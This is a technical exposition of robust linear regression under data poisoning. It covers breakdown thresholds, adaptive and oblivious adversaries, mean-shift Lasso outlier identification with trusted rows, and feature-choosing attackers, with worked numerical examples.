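The l1 loss is the better choice when the places and signs of the errors are fixed in advance and only their sizes are free. L1 regression then tolerates corruption in nearly 100% of the rows, while Wang and colleagues prove that the threshold is two thirds for every p below 1. Moving the fit by h reduces the residuals in about half of the corrupted rows and increases them in the other half, and under the l1 loss these effects cancel. With p below 1, the increases add almost nothing to the loss if the errors in those rows are very large, so only the reductions matter. Recovery then requires the clean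 share to exceed half the corrupted share, and the two are equal when two thirds of the rows are corrupted.

Hard thresholding repeatedly refits least squares without the rows that have large residuals. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, prove that it also recovers the exact model, even if the attacker chooses which labels to corrupt and what errors to add after seeing both X and β. They describe the existing exact-recovery theorems for l1 methods as limited by conditions such as the errors being independent of X, although Dwork and colleagues' theorem had removed that condition eight years earlier.

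The proven threshold for hard thresholding is 1/65 of the rows, or about 1.5%, much lower than for l1 regression. In Karmalkar and Price's experiment, it withstood more than that, but still less than l1 regression. A later version that allows Gaussian noise has a proven threshold of 0.01%, and only for errors chosen without regard to X. *A Novel Framework for Improving the Breakdown Point of Robust Regression Algorithms* (2023) adds prior information about β and adjusts it during the fit, with the aim of raising the threshold against adaptive attacks. Earlier work found that such priors bias the final estimate somewhat.

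Methods that estimate the corruption vector γ together with β, which would help in finding poisoned rows, also have weaker guarantees. One such method penalises the l1 norms of both β and γ. According to Karmalkar and Price, the first analysis of this method allowed a corrupted share that shrinks as the number of features grows. A later choice of penalty made the share constant, but the proof gives a value below 1%. Karmalkar and Price suspect that the method's true threshold is not close to 23.9% either.

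Classical robust estimators tolerate corruption of up to 50% of the labels, but all known ones take time that grows exponentially with the number of features. Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can tolerate any share below 50%.

### Two meanings of "oblivious"

Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that the two kinds of adversary are equivalent up to a polynomial increase in the number of examples, including when they change only labels. This seems to contradict the wide gap between l1 regression's thresholds for independent and adaptive errors.

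This is because "oblivious" has two meanings. In regression papers, oblivious errors are independent of the features. Blanc and Valiant's oblivious attacker changes the data distribution before the analyst draws the sample, and can make the false labels depend on the features in any way. For example, the attack that breaks l1 regression is oblivious in their sense. It replaces the response with xᵀβ′ wherever |xᵀ(β′ − β)| exceeds a cutoff, so the attacker has to know β and the distribution of the features, but not which rows the analyst will draw.

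The adaptive attacker's only extra knowledge is which examples are in the sample. Blanc and colleagues give an artificial case where this matters a lot, in which an algorithm checks whether the number of ones in a sample of coin flips is a multiple of 100. An attacker who sees the flips can change the answer by altering at most 50 of them, while one who can only bias the coin in advance has almost no influence on the answer.

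The general remedy is to collect a larger sample, let the attacker corrupt it, and run the algorithm on a random part. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works against attackers who add examples, and that statistical query algorithms don't need it for any standard type of corruption. Blanc and Valiant proved that the remedy works for all types. Their bound on the size of the larger sample is of order n⁴(log d)²/δ⁴, where n is the number of examples the algorithm uses, d is the number of values to which the attacker can change an example, and δ is the tolerated difference in the algorithm's behaviour. With 100 examples, binary labels and δ = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constant factors.

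For some tasks, an adaptive attacker unavoidably increases the number of examples needed. For instance, suppose an analyst wants to estimate the size of an unknown subset of m values from examples drawn uniformly from it, while an attacker removes some of the examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about √m examples against an oblivious attacker and about m against an adaptive one. If the examples can take infinitely many values, the equivalence between oblivious and adaptive attackers can fail altogether. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds examples but not when an adaptive one does. They call their problem "somewhat contrived".

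L1 regression needs no subsampling because its 23.9% guarantee already holds against adaptive attackers. The equivalence also does not justify applying the near-100% theorems for independent errors to poisoned data.

### With noise, the error stops shrinking

Ordinary noise lets an attacker hide changes to the labels. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the attacker wants data from β to look like data from a nearby β′. In each row, the attacker compares the response's probability under the two models. If the response is at least as probable under β′, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker keeps it with probability equal to its probability under β′ divided by its probability under β, and replaces it the rest of the time with a response that is more probable under β′ than under β. If the replacements are drawn in the right proportions, the result has exactly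 the same distribution as clean data from β′.

The attacker has to change more responses where |xᵀ(β′ − β)| is large, because the two models' predictions differ more there. With standard Gaussian features, changing 10% of the responses on average is enough to make the data look as if they came from a β′ about 0.32σ away from β. Collecting more rows doesn't help the analyst tell the two apart, because the corrupted data have the same distribution as clean data from β′.

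Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, prove that when the probability of corruption may vary with the features and only its average has to equal ε, the best possible error is of order

σ(√(p/n) + ε)

Only the first term shrinks as rows are added. Dalalyan and Thompson showed in 2019 that Huber regression, and therefore the mean-shift Lasso, achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. So no other estimator could do much better against an attacker who picks the rows, at least while the corrupted share is small.

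The 2026 paper mainly studies a weaker attacker. Rows are selected for corruption at random, each with the same probability ε, and the attacker then draws the false response from any distribution, which may depend on that row's features. The hiding attack now fails on rows with large features, because it would have to change more than a fraction ε of their responses. Those rows therefore still carry information about β.

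With one feature, the analyst can exploit this by running l1 regression only on the rows where |x| exceeds a cutoff t. An error of a given size in the response then changes the slope less, and the attacker's contribution falls from about σε to σε/t. A higher cutoff leaves fewer rows, so t can grow only slowly with n. The best possible error, with any number of features, is of order

σ(√(p/n) + ε/√log(nε²/p + e))

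where e is the base of the natural logarithm. This does tend to zero as rows are added, but extremely slowly. With one feature and 10% corruption, a million rows divide the attacker's term by about 3, and a billion rows by about 4. For a million rows, the recommended cutoff is about 2.1, which leaves only some 32,000 rows for the fit.

Features with heavier tails speed this up. For Laplace-type features, the formula contains the logarithm itself instead of its square root. But a single Laplace feature lowers the l1 threshold from 23.9% to 18.7%, because an attacker who chooses which rows to corrupt can exploit the same extreme rows that help the analyst when corruption is random.

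With many features, no simple cutoff works. For 100 Gaussian features, nearly every row has a length close to 10, so no group of rows is unusually long. A row can still be extreme in one direction, but the optimal estimator searches over all directions, which takes too long. Plain l1 regression is fast but only achieves an error rate of σ(√(p/n) + ε).

Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that fast algorithms can't do better. To reduce the error to σδ, with δ well below ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or at least one average so precise that the number of rows needed to estimate it is of order p raised to a multiple of (ε/δ)². This number is polynomial in p for a fixed ratio ε/δ, but the degree grows without limit as δ shrinks. They prove a similar bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials. For independent errors, the corresponding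 gap between fast and unlimited computation is at most quadratic. For an analyst limited to such algorithms, the attacker's term therefore stays of order σε whether the attacker or chance picks the rows.

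## Theorems on naming the corrupted rows

When l1 regression recovers the exact model from noiseless data, the corrupted rows are those with nonzero residuals. With noise, identifying them requires a separate theorem, which Zhang and colleagues prove for the mean-shift Lasso. They state its conditions for a given set of features and corrupted rows, so the theorem also covers an attacker who sees the features before choosing which rows to corrupt, provided the conditions hold for those rows.

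### The objective with a trusted pool

In the film example, the company can also pay an expert to rate some films. Zhang and colleagues add m such trusted rows, with features x̃ⱼ and responses ỹⱼ, to the mean-shift Lasso:

minimise over β and γ:  1/(2n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ − γᵢ)² + η/(2m) · Σⱼ (ỹⱼ − x̃ⱼᵀβ)² + λ Σᵢ |γᵢ|

The trusted rows get no shift variables, because nobody has tampered with them. The analyst chooses the weight η, which makes each trusted row count ηn/m times as much as an ordinary row. Apart from the trusted pool, the method is Nguyen and Tran's extended Lasso without its penalty on β.

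An earlier paper, *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018), also used trusted rows for debugging. It looked for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model predict the trusted items correctly. Human experts would then check the rows whose labels had changed. Because this search is combinatorial and testing each candidate set requires training a new model, the paper used a continuous approximation instead. For linear regression, the objective above is already convex.

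### Removing the model from the problem

Since the aim is the list, Zhang and colleagues eliminate β. For any given γ, the best β is the least-squares fit to y − γ. Without a trusted pool, the residuals of that fit are P(y − γ), where

P = I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

is the matrix that turns responses into least-squares residuals. The problem becomes

minimise over γ:  1/(2n) · ‖Py − Pγ‖² + λ Σᵢ |γᵢ|

This is an ordinary Lasso with the shifts as the unknown weights and P as the feature matrix. A trusted pool adds m suitably weighted rows to X and y, and the same step applies.

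Column i of P holds the residuals that an error of 1 in row i produces across the whole dataset. The five-row example has x from 1 to 5 and an error of 10 in row 3. Ten times the third column is (−0.55, −1.09, 8.36, −2.18, −2.73), which matches the least-squares residuals given earlier. Each row has its own pattern of residuals, and the Lasso approximates the observed residuals by combining a few of these patterns.

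Statisticians had already studied when the Lasso selects the right columns. For Gaussian matrices, *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* gives a number of observations above which it succeeds with high probability and another below which it fails. In the debugging problem, the training set's features determine the columns of P, so the theorem needs conditions on P itself.

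### The three conditions

**Minimum eigenvalue.** The block of P that belongs to the corrupted rows must have a positive smallest eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is the minimum share of the errors' squared size that remains in the residuals, whatever values the errors take. It is zero if some combination of errors looks exactly like a change in β, for instance because a feature is nonzero only in corrupted rows. In other words, the clean rows must determine β on their own.

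**Mutual incoherence.** Suppose the errors are large, so that each corrupted row pulls on the fit with a clipped residual of nλ or −nλ. The clean rows must balance that pull with residuals of their own, and if one of these exceeds nλ, the fit flags a clean row. The incoherence α is the largest residual that any clean row could need, in units of nλ and without noise, over all possible signs of the errors:

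α = max (clean rows i) of  Σ (corrupted rows j) |xᵢᵀ(CᵀC)⁻¹xⱼ|

where C is the matrix of the clean rows' features. The condition is α < 1. Put in terms of the dual certificate, the least-squares certificate must stay within its bounds whatever the signs are. With one feature, α is the largest clean |x| times the sum of the corrupted |x|, divided by the sum of the clean x².

**Smallest corruption.** Every error must be larger than a bound G, which has two parts. One is the noise that would remain in the estimated shifts even if the analyst knew which rows to give a shift. The other is the shrinkage from the penalty, which pulls each shift towards zero by nλ, and by more once the fit has tilted towards the bad rows. In the five-row example there is no noise and nλ is 1, so G is 55/46, or about 1.20, which is how far the estimated shift of 8.80 fell short of the true 10.

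Zhang and colleagues prove that if the eigenvalue and incoherence conditions hold and λ is large enough, every flagged row is corrupted (subset support recovery) and no estimated shift is off by more than G. If the smallest-corruption condition also holds, the flagged rows are exactly the corrupted ones (exact support recovery), because a true shift larger than G can't be estimated as zero.

"Large enough" means that nλ is at least 2/(1 − α) times the largest noise term left in the clean rows. The factor 1/(1 − α) appears because the corrupted rows' pull uses up a fraction α of the clean rows' allowance, which leaves 1 − α for noise. The smallest error the theorem covers is therefore at least of order σ√(log n). For general random features, Zhang and colleagues' bound also grows with the square root of the number of corrupted rows, so 100 corrupted rows add a factor of 10.

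### An accurate model with a wrong list

The incoherence condition is stricter than any condition l1 regression requires to recover the model. The table shows what happens in the five-row example, with a true slope of 2 and nλ = 1, when 10 is added to the responses of different rows.

| Corrupted rows | Smallest eigenvalue | Incoherence α | Slope, l1 regression | Slope, mean-shift Lasso | Rows the Lasso flags |
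|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.07 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 2 | 2.40 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.25 | 1.93 | 4 | 3.92 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

With rows 3 and 4 corrupted, l1 regression still finds the exact slope, and its residuals are zero on every clean row. The mean-shift Lasso flags clean row 5 along with the corrupted rows, and no choice of λ gives the right list. Reducing λ shrinks both the slope error and the threshold in proportion to nλ, so row 5's residual stays at twice the threshold. Increasing λ drops row 4 from the list before it drops row 5.

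With rows 4 and 5 corrupted, the Lasso flags all three clean rows (swamping) and misses row 5 (masking). These are the errors that She and Owen found with the l1 penalty when outlying rows have high leverage.

More features make the condition harder to meet. Suppose there are 10,000 rows with 100 standard Gaussian features, and an attacker controls the responses of 12% of the rows, picked at random. The attacker chooses one clean row i and gives the error in each corrupted row j the sign of xᵢᵀxⱼ. A typical row has length 10, so the average |xᵢᵀxⱼ| is about 8, and the chosen row needs a residual of about 8 × 1,200/8,800, or 1.09 times nλ. Because this exceeds nλ, the fit flags the row, while almost no other clean row is affected. In the film example, the hired raters could get an honest user banned this way.

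The length of a typical row grows with the square root of the number of features, so the corrupted share needed for this falls as features are added. The 23.9% threshold for recovering the model with Gaussian features does not depend on the number of features. Nguyen and Tran's theorem allows nearly all rows to be corrupted, but it does not contradict this because it assumes the features are drawn independently of the errors, which makes most of the terms xᵢᵀxⱼ cancel.

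Part of the trouble is that λ in the mean-shift Lasso sets both how strongly a bad row can pull on the fit and the threshold for flagging rows. With a threshold of 4.3σ, the attack on the chosen row moves its residual by about 4.7σ. Under l1 regression on the same data, the residual would move by only about 1.4σ, so an analyst who fitted with l1 regression and then applied the 4.3σ threshold separately would usually not flag the row. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover that two-step procedure.

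### What trusted rows change

Trusted rows enter the incoherence formula by adding (ηn/m) · X̃ᵀX̃ to CᵀC, where X̃ holds their features. The effect is easiest to see when each row involves only one feature. If a corrupted row has size r in that feature and the only clean row has size f, the incoherence is |r/f|, so the corrupted row must be the smaller of the two. (The main text of the paper has this inequality the wrong way round in one place, but the appendix has it right.) A trusted row of size w lowers the incoherence to

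|r f| / (f² + (ηn/m) w²)

With r = 2, f = 1 and ηn/m = 1, the incoherence is 2 without the trusted row and below 1 with it when w > 1. If no single trusted row is large enough, several smaller ones with the same sum of squares work equally well. Trusted rows make no difference if they involve only features that no corrupted row involves.

When the trusted rows come from the same distribution as the others and far outnumber the features, the incoherence falls by a factor of about 1 + ηn/(n − t), where t is the number of corrupted rows. The minimum eigenvalue cannot fall. But a small pool of trusted rows can raise the incoherence. Zhang and colleagues give an example with eight rows and three features in which two trusted rows raise it from 0.96 to 1.28, so the condition no longer holds.

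Giving the trusted rows a very large weight relaxes the eigenvalue condition and, if the pool is large, the incoherence condition, but it also amplifies the noise in those rows. The theorem then requires a larger λ, so it guarantees an exact list only when the errors are larger. The required λ does not rise as long as a trusted row counts at most L times as much as an ordinary one, where L is the noise variance of ordinary rows divided by that of trusted rows. If both kinds are equally noisy, L is 1, and 100 trusted rows drawn at random improve the incoherence about as much as 100 more clean rows would, which is about 1% in a dataset of 10,000. A small pool is therefore useful mainly if the analyst picks its rows well. How to choose η optimally is an open question.

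### Choosing λ without knowing the noise

The smallest λ that the theorem allows depends on the noise, the incoherence and the set of corrupted rows, none of which the analyst knows. Cross-validation, the usual way to tune a Lasso, tests each candidate on held-out rows, and some of those may be corrupted as well. Zhang and colleagues propose this search instead:

1. Start with a λ so large that the fit flags nothing.
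2. Run the fit, remove the flagged rows, and refit least squares on the rest.
3. Estimate the noise level from the median absolute residual of the refit.
4. Stop if no residual exceeds a set multiple of that estimate, where the multiple grows with √(log n). Otherwise halve λ and return to step 2.

If a large error is still among the unflagged rows, its residual stands out and the search continues. If every λ between some λ* and 2λ* gives the exact list, halving λ can't skip that range. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. The analyst has to supply one constant, which depends on the corrupted share and the shape of the noise distribution. A cautious value is safe and only makes the search less sensitive.

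The proof that this search ends with the exact list requires many rows and very large errors. The number of rows, n, must be at least of order p² log n, where p is the number of features. For 100 features, that is well over 100,000 rows even if the unspecified constant is 1. With 10,000 rows, a tenth of them corrupted, and Gaussian noise, the smallest error must be at least 35σ, even under the most favourable choice of constants.

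The theorem also caps the largest error, at a multiple of

σ√(log 2n) · n^(1/2 + c) / t

where c is a number between 0 and 1/2 and t is again the number of corrupted rows. The cap looks odd, since huge errors should be the easiest to find. It comes from the least-squares refit in step 2. While some corrupted rows remain unflagged, their errors leak into the residuals of the clean rows and distort the noise estimate, and the proof needs that leak to be small. If a fixed share of the rows is corrupted, t grows in proportion to n, and the cap eventually drops below the smallest error that the theorem allows. So for large datasets the guarantee covers only a corrupted share that shrinks as rows are added. An attacker is under no obligation to respect either limit, although a violation removes only the guarantee and need not make the search fail.

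A later method has no cap on the size of the errors. Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, alternate between Huber regression and a robust estimate of the noise level. To estimate the noise level, they divide the rows into blocks, average the absolute residuals in each block, and take a multiple of the median of these averages. A few corrupted rows can spoil only a few blocks, however large their errors. The analyst starts with a deliberate overestimate of the noise level, and each round lowers it until it is within a constant factor of the true level.

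An adversary may choose both the places and the sizes of the errors. If k of the p weights are nonzero, the number of rows must be much larger than k log(p/k), which is far below p² in most cases. If a share ε of the rows is corrupted, the attacker's contribution to the error in β is of order σε√(log 1/ε). The logarithm appears because the proof must cover every possible placement of the errors, and Sasai and Fujisawa note that it disappears if the places are random.

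Their theorems bound the error in the weights but don't cover identifying the corrupted rows. With the constants in the proof, the Huber loss changes from quadratic to linear at a threshold of at least 72 times the average absolute noise. A threshold that high only worsens the constant in the bound for β, but using it to flag rows would miss almost any poison. The ease of tuning the fit therefore doesn't yet extend to choosing which rows to flag.

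### Many small errors

An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged can deliberately violate the smallest-corruption condition. For example, suppose a dataset has n = 10,000 rows, one standard Gaussian feature x, and noise of standard deviation σ. The analyst flags rows whose residual exceeds σ√(2 log n), or about 4.3σ. At this threshold, only about one clean dataset in six has any row flagged. The attacker picks the 100 rows with the largest |x| and shifts each response by 3σ, upwards where x is positive and downwards where it is negative.

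These rows have |x| above 2.58, and their average |x| is 2.89. Since the sum of x² over all rows is about 10,000, the least-squares slope moves by

3σ × 100 × 2.89 / 10,000 ≈ 0.087σ

The standard error of the slope is σ/√10,000 = 0.01σ, so the attacker has moved the slope by nearly nine standard errors. Yet even an analyst who knew the true slope would flag only about 10 of the 100 rows, those whose noise adds more than 1.3σ in the same direction as the shift. An analyst using the fitted slope would flag only 6, because the line has tilted towards the shifted rows and reduced their residuals by about 0.25σ.

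The other two conditions hold comfortably, with a minimum eigenvalue of 0.92 and an incoherence of 0.08. The list probably contains no clean rows, as subset recovery guarantees, but it omits 94 of the 100 corrupted rows.

Huber regression with the same threshold barely helps, because the unflagged rows pull as hard as they do in least squares. A lower changeover limits their pull, at a price:

| Fit | Error in slope | Threshold for flagging | Shifted rows flagged (of 100) | Clean rows flagged (of 9,900) |
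|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.087σ | 4.3σ | 6 | 0.2 |
| Huber, changeover at 4.3σ | 0.086σ | 4.3σ | 6 | 0.2 |
| Huber, changeover at 1.345σ | 0.051σ | 1.345σ | 93 | 1,770 |
| L1 regression | 0.039σ | 4.3σ | 8 | 0.2 |

The changeover at 1.345σ is a standard choice for estimating β. When used to flag rows, it catches most of the shifted ones, but 95% of the rows it flags are clean. L1 regression more than halves the error in the slope but hardly improves the list of flagged rows. Deleting the flagged rows and refitting doesn't help much either. After the 6 rows are gone, the least-squares slope is still off by about 0.078σ.

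A test of the 100 rows with the largest |x| as a group would easily detect the attack, because their residuals are shifted in the direction of x by 2.75σ on average, with a standard error of 0.1σ. But if the attacker had shifted only some of those rows, the test would not identify which ones to remove.

An analyst who can tolerate some false flags can pursue a less demanding goal, which is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of clean rows among the flagged ones. Virouleau, Guilloux and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *High-dimensional robust regression and outliers detection with SLOPE*, objecting that earlier theorems on naming outliers need very large errors. Their penalty on the shifts is a sorted l1 norm, which gives the largest shift the highest weight, the second largest a slightly lower weight, and so on. In one version, with 10,000 rows, the weight on the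 hundredth-largest shift is 27% below the weight on the largest. A borderline row is therefore easier to flag once the fit has found many clear outliers.

Virouleau and colleagues prove that, for suitable rates, the false discovery rate stays under control and the share of outliers found tends to 100%. Both results are asymptotic and assume a known noise variance. They also require a form of incoherence, so that predictions from the features can't resemble a sparse list of errors.

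### A game against an all-knowing attacker

The trusted pool is most valuable when the analyst chooses it well, and Zhang and colleagues treat that choice as a game. A "bug generator" can add any errors to at most t responses, and a "debugger" can have an expert supply the correct responses for m training rows. The bug generator knows the features, the true model, the method, and which rows the debugger will verify. In this noiseless setting, the debugger then minimises ‖γ‖₁ subject to y = Xβ + γ and to β fitting every verified response exactly. There are fewer verified rows than features, because otherwise the verified rows could be enough to determine β on their own.

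A rival model β + v passes the expert's checks only if it agrees with the true model on all verified rows, that is, if xᵢᵀv = 0 for each of them. The vector u = Xv contains the differences between the two models' predictions over the whole training set. The vectors u produced by rival models that pass the checks, together with the zero vector, form the null space in the theorem. The cone in the theorem contains every vector in which some t entries account for at least half of the total absolute value. The debugger is safe if the null space and the cone share only the zero vector.

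Except for the verified rows, this condition is the same as the half-the-weight condition that gives the 23.9% threshold for Gaussian features. Each verified label rules out some rival models, so the attacker has fewer directions in which to move the fit.

The same argument as for that threshold shows that the condition is sufficient. The fit can return γ − u instead of γ only if at least half of the total absolute value of u is in the corrupted rows, and u would then be in the cone.

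If the cone and the null space share a nonzero u, the bug generator can use the attack that defeats l1 regression above the threshold, setting the errors equal to u on the t rows where u is largest. The true corruption vector then at best ties with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues show that the bug generator can always make the fit return a wrong pattern of signs, so that it flags a clean row, misses a corrupted one, or gets the direction of an error wrong. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for recovering the signs against every attack on t responses.

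### Picking the labels to verify

Whether the condition holds depends on the features, t and the verified rows, but not on the responses, so the debugger can choose which labels to verify before seeing any. Verifying the rows with the highest leverage, a natural choice, can go wrong, as a small example shows. The example has six rows and two features, the attacker can change one response, and the expert can verify one.

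| Row | Features | Leverage | Share of its feature's total absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.57 | 40% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | (0, 1) | 0.14 each | 20% each |

Row 3 has the highest leverage, but a false response there does no harm because rows 4, 5 and 6 together outweigh it. If the debugger uses the expert's time to verify row 3, the attacker changes row 1. Rows 1 and 2 are then inconsistent, and the data can't show which is right. Verifying either of them determines the first weight, and no single false response can then make the second weight wrong.

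In general, the debugger has to find the m rows that leave the attacker the least room. For a given set of verified rows, the attacker's best result is the largest possible value of

Σ (corrupted rows) |uᵢ| − Σ (other rows) |uᵢ|

over all choices of at most t corrupted rows and all u = Xv that vanish on the verified rows, with every |uᵢ| at most 1. If the only solution is u = 0, the debugger can't lose. Zhang and colleagues write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record which rows the expert verifies, which rows the attacker corrupts, and the sign of each uᵢ. The debugger minimises over the first set and the attacker maximises over everything else.

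The program takes a lot of computation to solve. Zhang and colleagues' implementation goes through every possible set of m rows and solves the attacker's problem for each. Choosing 3 rows out of 20 requires solving 1,140 problems, and choosing 10 out of 1,000 requires about 2.6 × 10²³. They mention faster algorithms for problems of this type but did not compare them. Their debugger also chooses all the rows at once. In practice, an analyst would more likely verify a few labels, refit, and use the result to pick the next ones. Zhang and colleagues leave the theory of such adaptive strategies open.

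The guarantee holds only for noiseless data. The null-space condition does not depend on the size of the errors, because without noise even a tiny error is visible once the model is right. With noise, even a debugger with the exact model would miss the 3σ shifts above. Zhang and colleagues test the strategy on noisy data, but they have no theorem for that case.

Both the game and the support-recovery theorems also assume that the attacker changes only responses. The debugger uses X to choose which responses to verify, and the expert supplies the correct response for features that actually occurred. If the attacker also changes features, the debugger's choice depends partly on data the attacker wrote, and the expert may be asked about features that never occurred.

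## Theorems for an attacker who also chooses the features

With Gaussian features and no noise, an attacker who changes only the responses has to corrupt nearly a quarter of the rows to mislead l1 regression, but an attacker who also chooses the features needs to corrupt only one.

### One row against five

Suppose the attacker adds a sixth row with x = 20 and y = 0 to the five clean rows, which have x = 1 to 5 and y = 2x. The l1 slope is the median of the ratios y/x, weighted by |x|. The clean rows have a ratio of 2 and a total weight of 15, while the new row has a ratio of 0 and a weight of 20, so the slope drops to 0. The attacker could set the slope to any other value by changing y in the new row. The table shows the residuals, with nλ = 1 for the mean-shift Lasso.

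| Row | x | y | Residual, least squares | Residual, l1 regression | Residual, mean-shift Lasso | On the Lasso's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 1.96 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.52 | 4 | 3.93 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5.27 | 6 | 5.89 | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 7.03 | 8 | 7.85 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8.79 | 10 | 9.81 | yes |
| 6 (poisoned) | 20 | 0 | −4.84 | 0 | −0.75 | no |

The l1 fit passes exactly through the poisoned row, row 6, and leaves residuals of 2 to 10 on the clean ones. The mean-shift Lasso flags all five clean rows but not row 6. No other λ would make it flag row 6, because the row would then pull the slope down with a force of 20 × nλ, and the clean rows can pull back with at most 15 × nλ.

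Here the method flags every clean row (swamping) and misses the only poisoned row (masking), so an analyst who deleted the flagged rows and refitted would train on the poisoned row alone.

The true corruption vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −40), since the correct model predicts 40 for the sixth row. The l1 fit returns (2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 0) instead, because its absolute values add up to 30 rather than 40. Minimizing the number of nonzero entries would have given the right answer, since the true vector has one and the l1 solution has five. Minimizing the sum can replace minimizing the count only as long as no row's features are too large.

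Zhang and colleagues' conditions for an exact list apply to any features, including ones an attacker chose, but such an attacker can easily violate them. The incoherence here is 5 × 20/55, or 1.82, well above the limit of 1. An attacker can violate the incoherence condition with a smaller x than it takes to mislead l1 regression. If x in the sixth row were between 11 and 15, l1 regression would still find the right slope, but any λ that made the mean-shift Lasso flag row 6 would make it flag row 5 too.

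Anyone who looks at the features will notice x = 20 among values from 1 to 5. Discarding every row with x above 5 would force the attacker to use four rows at x = 5 instead of one at x = 20. With many features, an extreme row is harder to spot because its length can be ordinary. For example, with 100 standard Gaussian features, a row of all ones has ordinary entries and an ordinary length, yet it lies ten standard deviations from the centre in the direction that weights all features equally.

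### One row against every convex method

In sparse regression, only k of the p weights are nonzero, and the analyst often wants to know which k features matter. These features are the support of β, while the corrupted rows are the support of γ. A theorem about one support does not necessarily apply to the other.

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, prove that a single corrupted row can make a broad class of convex methods choose the wrong features. These methods minimise a convex loss of the residuals while capping the size of the weights, measured for instance by the l1 norm. The result requires only that the loss grows without limit as the residuals grow, that setting some residuals to zero never increases it, and that the measure of size treats all features alike. The class includes the mean-shift Lasso with an l1 penalty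 on the weights, which Nguyen and Tran had shown to withstand corruption of nearly all the responses.

The attacker picks k irrelevant features and assigns them the true weights. This false model is exactly as large as the true one, so it is within the cap. The attacker then writes one row that is zero in the relevant features and large in the chosen irrelevant ones, and sets its response to the false model's prediction. The false model fits this row perfectly, so its loss comes only from the clean rows, however large the entries are. Any model restricted to the relevant features predicts zero for the row, so its loss grows without limit as the attacker scales the row up, and once the row is large enough, no such model can minimize the loss.

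The theorem concerns only the support of β. The false model has zero residual in the poisoned row, so a list of suspect rows based on its residuals would omit that row.

### Exhaustive search and trimming

Counting errors would have given the right answer in the six-row example, but Chen and colleagues show that with noise, even an analyst with unlimited computing time can't rely on exhaustive search. Given n clean rows and n₁ corrupted ones, their search tries every set of n rows with every set of k features and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

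In their example, the k nonzero weights all equal 1 and the noise is as strong as the signal. The attacker writes rows that are zero in all the relevant features and sets one irrelevant feature equal to the response. A model that swaps a relevant feature for this irrelevant one fits every poisoned row exactly. The search can then keep all the poisoned rows and discard n₁ clean ones, along with their noise.

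If the features have variance 1, the swap raises the average squared error in the remaining clean rows from k to k + 2. Ignoring random fluctuations, the false combination wins when

(1 − n₁/n)(k + 2) < k

which means that n₁/n exceeds 2/(k + 2). For k = 100, about two poisoned rows per hundred clean ones are enough. The theorem, which allows for fluctuations, gives a number of the same order, n/k. The rows that the search discards serve as its list of outliers, and in the false combination every one of them is clean.

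Chen and colleagues propose a much simpler method. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's value by the response in every row, drops the n₁ products with the largest absolute values, and adds up the rest. It then selects the k features with the largest sums. A poisoned row's product stays in the sum only if it is no larger in absolute value than the clean products that were dropped, so its effect is limited. The method tolerates on the order of n/(√k log p) corrupted rows, and the analyst needs only an upper bound on their number.

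Leaving out constants, this is better than exhaustive search only when √k exceeds log p, which with 4,000 features means k above about 69. The method also doesn't produce a list of suspect rows, because it drops a different set of rows for each feature.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether clipping large values would protect the mean-shift Lasso. Their simulation had 1,600 clean rows and 4,000 features, ten of them relevant. The attacker first fitted a false model to the clean responses using only irrelevant features. In the poisoned rows, the relevant features were three standard deviations from zero, the responses had the opposite sign from the true model's predictions, and the irrelevant features were set so that the false model fit exactly. Chen and colleagues tried shrinking the largest entries before the fit, and also discarding the rows with the most large entries. Neither helped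 much. Beyond about 4% corruption, the Lasso methods returned weights close to zero, while the trimmed method still found more of the relevant features. The Lasso methods did worse despite an advantage: their penalties were tuned to minimise the error in the weights, which an analyst could not do without knowing the true weights.

### Filtering the features before the fit

Clipping handles entries or rows one at a time, whereas a filter can check for directions in which the rows as a group are too spread out. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) applies such a filter to the features and then runs Huber regression, l1 regression or least trimmed squares on the remaining rows.

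The filter finds the direction in which the features vary most. If the variance there is larger than clean features would produce, it removes rows at random, with a higher probability for rows further out in that direction, and repeats. One such rule removes each row with a probability equal to its squared distance from zero divided by the largest squared distance, so it always removes the furthest row. In the six-row example, this rule always removes row 6 and removes row 5 with a probability of 25/400, about 6%.

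Filtering restores the condition that protects l1 regression, which is that the poisoned rows account for less than half of the sum of |xᵀv| in every direction v. Suppose 5% of the remaining rows are poisoned and the filter has reduced the average of (xᵀv)² to at most 1.2 for every v of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the poisoned rows contribute at most √(0.05 × 1.2) ≈ 0.24 to the average of |xᵀv|. Clean standard Gaussian rows contribute roughly 0.7, even if the attacker has replaced the most extreme ones.

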